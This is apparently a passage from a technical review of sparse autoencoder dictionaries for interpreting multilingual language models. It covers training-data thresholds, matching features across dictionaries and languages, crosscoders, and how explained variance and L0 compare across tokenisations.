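A residual dictionary can worsen reconstruction of general text if it is trained on too few tokens. Koriagin and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%. If this is a relative change, like most percentages in the paper, explained variance would fall at worst from 0.719 to about 0.50, slightly below its value after full fine-tuning on Russian. With more than 200 million tokens, the change was less than 1%.

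The caption of the figure that tracks this gives a threshold of 50 million tokens instead, with problems below it and sufficient training above it. The figure covers only the dictionary for United Nations debates, and another language could need a different amount. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, 200 million tokens is the safer minimum.

A residual dictionary adds nothing when its features are inactive, so the poorly trained features must have been active on general text. They may respond to many kinds of text early in training and become more selective later. The researchers warn that the score on the new domain alone does not show when it is safe to stop training, so it is important to also measure the score on general text during training.

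This requirement is easy to meet for the seven languages in the study. The Russian text came from FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus, and all seven are among its ten largest languages. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), it contains 589 billion words of Russian and 75 billion of Dutch. Many other languages have far less:

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|
| Telugu | 891 million |
| Khmer | 667 million |
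| Swahili | 570 million |
| Welsh | 523 million |
| Amharic | 240 million |

All five are still among the 80 largest languages in the corpus. A word is often several tokens, so most of these languages could probably supply several hundred million tokens, but smaller languages would fall short. Repeating the text would lengthen training, but no experiment has tested whether it prevents the damage to general reconstruction.

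The text for small languages is also narrow. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. A residual dictionary for such a language might learn features for scripture rather than for the language in general.

### The cost of seven languages

Training a residual dictionary for each of the seven languages takes 7 billion tokens in total and adds 7,168 features altogether. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each dictionary in Gemma Scope. Koriagin and colleagues do not state the width of their Qwen dictionary, but adding 7,168 features to a Llama Scope dictionary with 32,768 features would make it about 22% wider. Fine-tuning a separate copy of that dictionary for each language would produce about 229,000 features in total.

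The saving in compute is much smaller because, as in Drori's experiment, most of the compute goes into running the language model. By a rough calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, training a residual dictionary takes only about 6% less compute than fine-tuning a full dictionary with 32,768 features on the same text.

The calculation also suggests that 1,024 features may be too few for the amount of compute. Training 4,096 would add only about 1% to the total compute and, by the frequency relation, capture concepts a quarter as common. The researchers varied the number of active features but did not report results for different widths, so it is unclear how much a wider residual dictionary would help.

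### Related languages and a joint alternative

Training the seven dictionaries independently may duplicate features. The researchers plotted the features with t-SNE, which places vectors on a flat map and is designed to keep similar ones close together. Russian features appeared next to Polish ones, Italian next to Portuguese and German next to Dutch, while the Japanese features formed their own cluster.

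The researchers conclude that the dictionaries capture relationships between the languages. The map also suggests that the dictionaries for related languages may have learned some of the same features, but it cannot show how many, because t-SNE preserves close neighbours better than larger distances and features in adjacent clusters may be similar without being interchangeable. If half of the features in each of the three related pairs had a duplicate in the other language, 1,536 of the 7,168 features (21%) would be redundant.

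A more direct test would be to use the Portuguese dictionary on Italian text. If this raised explained variance from 0.543 to nearly 0.742, the score with the Italian dictionary, a separate dictionary for Italian would add little. Researchers could also count how many Italian features have a close match among the Portuguese ones, and check whether the matching features activate on words with the same meaning.

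Koriagin and colleagues did not compare SAE Boost with a jointly trained multilingual dictionary. One such comparison could use a single residual dictionary with 7,168 features, trained on 1 billion tokens from each of the seven languages. It would use the same text and the same total number of features as the separate dictionaries, but related languages could share some features. Another could use a new general dictionary trained on English and the seven languages together.

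Residual dictionaries would still make it easier to add languages later. Adding an eighth language would take another billion tokens and leave the first seven dictionaries unchanged, whereas a joint dictionary would need further training on all the languages to avoid forgetting the old ones.

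## Comparing features from different dictionaries

Residual dictionaries for several languages can share one frozen general dictionary. Separate dictionaries number their features differently, so researchers have to work out which features correspond before comparing languages.

### What counts as the same feature

Suppose an English and a Hindi dictionary for the same layer of a model each contain a feature for hospitals. If both features represent the same concept in the model, each should activate when text in its language mentions hospitals, and removing either should have a similar effect on how the model uses the concept.

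Similar directions are useful but inconclusive evidence that two features represent the same concept. The model may represent hospitals by somewhat different directions in different languages, and two features with the same direction may be active on different tokens.

### Matching by direction

The simplest method compares each feature in dictionary A with every feature in dictionary B and takes the highest cosine similarity between their decoder directions:

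$$m_i = \max_j \frac{d_i^A \cdot d_j^B}{\|d_i^A\|\,\|d_j^B\|}$$

Researchers usually count a match if $m_i$ is at least 0.7. But several features can have the same nearest neighbour. English features for hospitals, clinics and nurses might all match one Hindi feature for medical care.

One-to-one assignment prevents this by giving each feature its own partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. The choice of method often makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the two methods matched almost the same features in dictionaries for GPT-2.

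One-to-one assignment pairs features even when they have no real counterpart. When Ghosh and colleagues matched a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, the method paired a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. A similarity threshold removes many such pairs. One-to-one assignment also can't represent splitting, where one English feature corresponds to several narrower Hindi ones.

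A threshold of 0.7 is too low to show that two features are interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match in a dictionary trained from another random seed, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. Removing the match closely reproduced the effect of removing the original feature for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary width.

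Li also compared what the two features add to the activations at the layer itself. The relative squared error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the activation strengths across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is 0 for identical features and 1 if the second feature is never active. Li's limit for a good match was 0.25.

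With $r = 1$ and $c = 0.95$, the error is about 0.20 if $\rho$ is also 0.95, but 1.05 if $\rho$ is 0.5. Two features can therefore point in nearly the same direction and still be poor substitutes. A pair with a direction similarity of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if the activation strengths are perfectly proportional. On the first set of test images, Li's rule based on this error mispredicted the result of the output test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

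### Matching by activity on parallel sentences

Researchers can instead compare when features are active. They would run the English dictionary on English sentences and the Hindi dictionary on translations of them, average each feature's activation over each sentence, and calculate the correlation

$$\rho_{ij} = \operatorname{corr}_s\left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{en}}(s),\ \bar{f}_j^{\,\text{hi}}(s)\right)$$

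over all sentence pairs $s$. The averages are necessary because English and Hindi tokens do not line up. This method can match features with different directions, and researchers can combine it with one-to-one assignment.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) used a similar method, matching features by their average activation on each of 50,000 images. Matching by activity and matching by direction ranked several training methods in the same order of consistency. This supports using either one to compare training methods, but it doesn't show that both pair the same features.

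Parallel sentences can also produce false matches. Hospitals and doctors often appear in the same sentences, so an English feature for hospitals may match a Hindi feature for doctors. Rare concepts are even harder to match, because a feature that is active in only one of 1,000 sentences will correlate almost perfectly with any other feature that is active only in that sentence.

Checking the active words by hand, or removing the matched features and comparing the effects, would expose many of these errors.

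### Random seeds as a baseline

Even two dictionaries trained on the same English text differ a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) varied only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. It counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

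Two Llama 3 8B dictionaries of about 131,000 features each shared 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Wider dictionaries and those with more active features per token overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. TopK dictionaries were less stable than ReLU ones, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off lets training settle on different solutions more easily.

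If an English and a Hindi dictionary of this kind share 30% of their features, the mismatch is therefore not evidence that the model represents the two languages differently. A feature missing from one dictionary also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. For example, one Pythia dictionary had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the closest feature in another dictionary was unrelated.

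The baseline varies too much with the model and the training text to borrow from another experiment. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the Pile and found that 54% of features matched across seeds for GPT-2 Small, but only 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Pythia 2.8B, the share ranged from 13% on a collection of instructions to 29% on text the model had written itself. Hindi dictionaries could therefore have a lower baseline than English ones.

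However, many unstable features may matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

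The unstable features also spanned similar subspaces in different dictionaries, though their individual directions differed. Training apparently divided the same region of activation space in different ways. Comparing the subspaces spanned by English and Hindi features might therefore reveal overlap that matching individual features misses.

### Does the text matter more than the seed?

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) compares the effects of text and seed in GPT-2 Small. The experiment used TopK dictionaries with 12,288 features and nearest-neighbour matching by decoder direction.

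| Difference between the dictionaries | Features that match |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 55–56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

Dictionaries trained on two different broad collections of text had about half as many matching features as dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds. Training on TinyStories, a collection of simple artificial stories, produced even fewer matches. Narrower dictionaries were more stable across seeds, with 71 to 83% of features matching at a width of 3,072.

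These figures may understate the effect of the text, because the dictionaries trained on different text appear to have used the same seed, and identical starting weights can make features more similar. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier comparison of Gemma Scope dictionaries, which all started from one seed.

The result may not hold for larger models or other languages, because all the text was English and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. If only 11% of features match across seeds, as in the Llama dictionaries of Cho and colleagues, changing the text can't lower the share much further. No published study appears to have run the same comparison between human languages.

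A study comparing dictionaries trained on different languages would need at least two dictionaries per language. Suppose two English dictionaries share 40% of their features, two Hindi ones share 36%, and English–Hindi pairs share 30%. The language difference would then reduce matching by about a fifth, from an average of 38% to 30%. Without the same-language comparisons, a researcher might wrongly attribute the whole 70% mismatch to language.

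The dictionaries should also have the same width, sparsity and amount of training text. Ghosh and colleagues found that many features are still unstable after 50 million tokens, so a Hindi dictionary trained on a tenth as much text as an English one could look different for that reason alone.

### How many features are duplicates?

Separate dictionaries also repeat the concepts that languages share. If $L$ languages share $S$ concepts and each has $P$ language-specific concepts, and every concept needs one feature, a joint dictionary needs $S + LP$ features, while separate dictionaries need $L(S + P)$ in total.

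The table gives two illustrative cases for 20 languages. The numbers are invented, but in both cases each language has 12,200 concepts.

| Shared concepts | Specific concepts per language | One joint dictionary | Twenty separate dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 200 | 16,000 | 244,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,200 | 225,000 | 244,000 |

In the first case, 228,000 of the features in the separate dictionaries are duplicates. In the second, a joint dictionary saves only 8% of the features. If the joint dictionary had just 16,000 features, it could cover all the shared concepts but only about 7% of the language-specific ones, so separate dictionaries would be much better for studying individual languages.

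How much languages share depends partly on the model's own training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) studied the multilingual model BLOOM at several stages of training. Early on, BLOOM often had separate features for English and French grammar, such as an English-only feature for main verbs. Many of these later merged into features for both languages. The first case may therefore be more realistic for a fully trained multilingual model than for an early version.

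The calculation assumes that training finds every concept and gives it exactly one feature. In practice, splitting would increase all the totals, and training would miss some of the rarer concepts.

### Sharing features from the start

A joint dictionary requires no feature matching. Features in a frozen general dictionary keep their identities, so only the residual features need matching, because feature 12 in the Russian residual dictionary may not correspond to feature 12 in the Polish one.

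Crosscoders are another option. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, developed them to compare layers and models, and one could replace the four unaligned Tiny Aya dictionaries. For several languages, a basic crosscoder calculates one sparse code from all the activation vectors together and uses it to reconstruct each one:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{\text{enc}}^{l} x_l + b\right), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{l} f + c_l$$

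Here $x_l$ is the activation vector for language $l$. Each language has its own encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}^{l}$ and decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}^{l}$. The vectors $b$ and $c_l$ are constants. A feature has the same activation strength across languages but can have a different direction in each.

A crosscoder over $L$ sets of activations takes about as much compute to train as $L$ separate dictionaries of the same width. In a test on the 18 layers of one model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the crosscoder made better use of its features but needed about twice as much compute as separate dictionaries to reach the same loss.

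Languages are also harder to align than models. Two models with the same tokeniser can read the same text and produce a pair of vectors for each token, but an English sentence and its Hindi translation have different tokens. Bhatia and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors in each sentence, which loses information about individual words. They matched sentences by broad policy topic and length, but parallel sentences would help a crosscoder learn common concepts better.

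### False language-specific features

Researchers usually identify shared features in a crosscoder by the lengths of their decoder directions. Bhatia and colleagues counted a feature as shared if its longest direction was at most four times as long as its shortest. They counted a feature as language-specific if its longest direction was at least four times as long as its second longest.

A sparsity penalty can distort these lengths. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model were not specific to it.

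One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length $m$ to the activation in one language, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length $u$. With the activation strength held fixed, training minimises

$$(m-u)^2 + \lambda u$$

which gives $u = m - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a contribution of 4 in English shrinks to 3.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in Hindi disappears. The feature then looks specific to English even though the model uses it in both languages.

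The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with a separate feature for each model, or in this case for each language. Minder and colleagues greatly reduced both problems with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features without penalising their decoder lengths. They also tested whether a feature that appeared specific to one model helped to explain the other model's activations.

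Bhatia and colleagues used both measures and added a control. They trained another crosscoder after shuffling the languages, so any language-specific features it found had to be artefacts. They trusted the split into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder found at least twice as many specific features as the control.

Even a genuine difference may be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report preliminary evidence that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and respond to several unrelated concepts. Language-specific features might have the same problem, so a count of them is of little use unless we also check what they represent.

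### Explained variance across languages

The usual measures of dictionary quality are also hard to compare between languages. Explained variance, for example, is measured relative to how much each language's activations vary.

Suppose English has a variance of 100 and an error of 20, while Hindi has a variance of 50 and an error of 15. Explained variance is 0.80 in English and 0.70 in Hindi, although the Hindi error is smaller. The dictionary misses a larger share of the variation in Hindi, but this does not mean that the reconstruction harms the model's performance more in Hindi than in English.

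The score also depends on which average the researcher subtracts. Suppose the Hindi variance is 50 around the Hindi average but 100 around the average for all languages, because Hindi activations are shifted as a group. With an error of 25, explained variance is 0.50 using the Hindi average and 0.75 using the average for all languages. A dictionary can therefore get a fairly good score with the all-language average just by capturing the shift that Hindi activations share.

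Bhatia and colleagues standardised each language's activations before training by subtracting their average and dividing by the typical size of the remaining variation. This keeps a language with larger activations from dominating the loss. It also puts explained variance on a common relative scale, but equal scores can still correspond to different effects on the model's predictions.

### L0 and tokenisation

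L0 counts active features per token, so it depends on how the tokeniser divides the text. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens in English and 50 in Hindi. If L0 is 50 in English and 30 in Hindi, the dictionary uses 1,000 activations for the English sentence and 1,500 for the Hindi one, even though the Hindi code is sparser per token. Under TopK, every token has the same maximum number of active features, so a sentence can have more activations in a language where it is split into more tokens.

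The rise in the model's loss has the same problem. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 50 in Hindi, a rise of 0.20 per token in English adds 4 to the loss on the whole sentence, while a rise of 0.10 in Hindi adds 5, so Hindi looks better per token but worse per sentence. Bhatia and colleagues found that their Turkish results varied most between models. They suspect that tokenisation also affected these results, because tokenisers split long Turkish words in different ways.

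With parallel text, researchers can report L0 and loss per sentence as well as per token. Comparing two dictionaries on the same Hindi text is even safer, because the tokens and the variance are the same for both. If explained variance is 0.60 for the first dictionary and 0.70 for the second at the same L0, the second reconstructs Hindi better, regardless of the scores for English.
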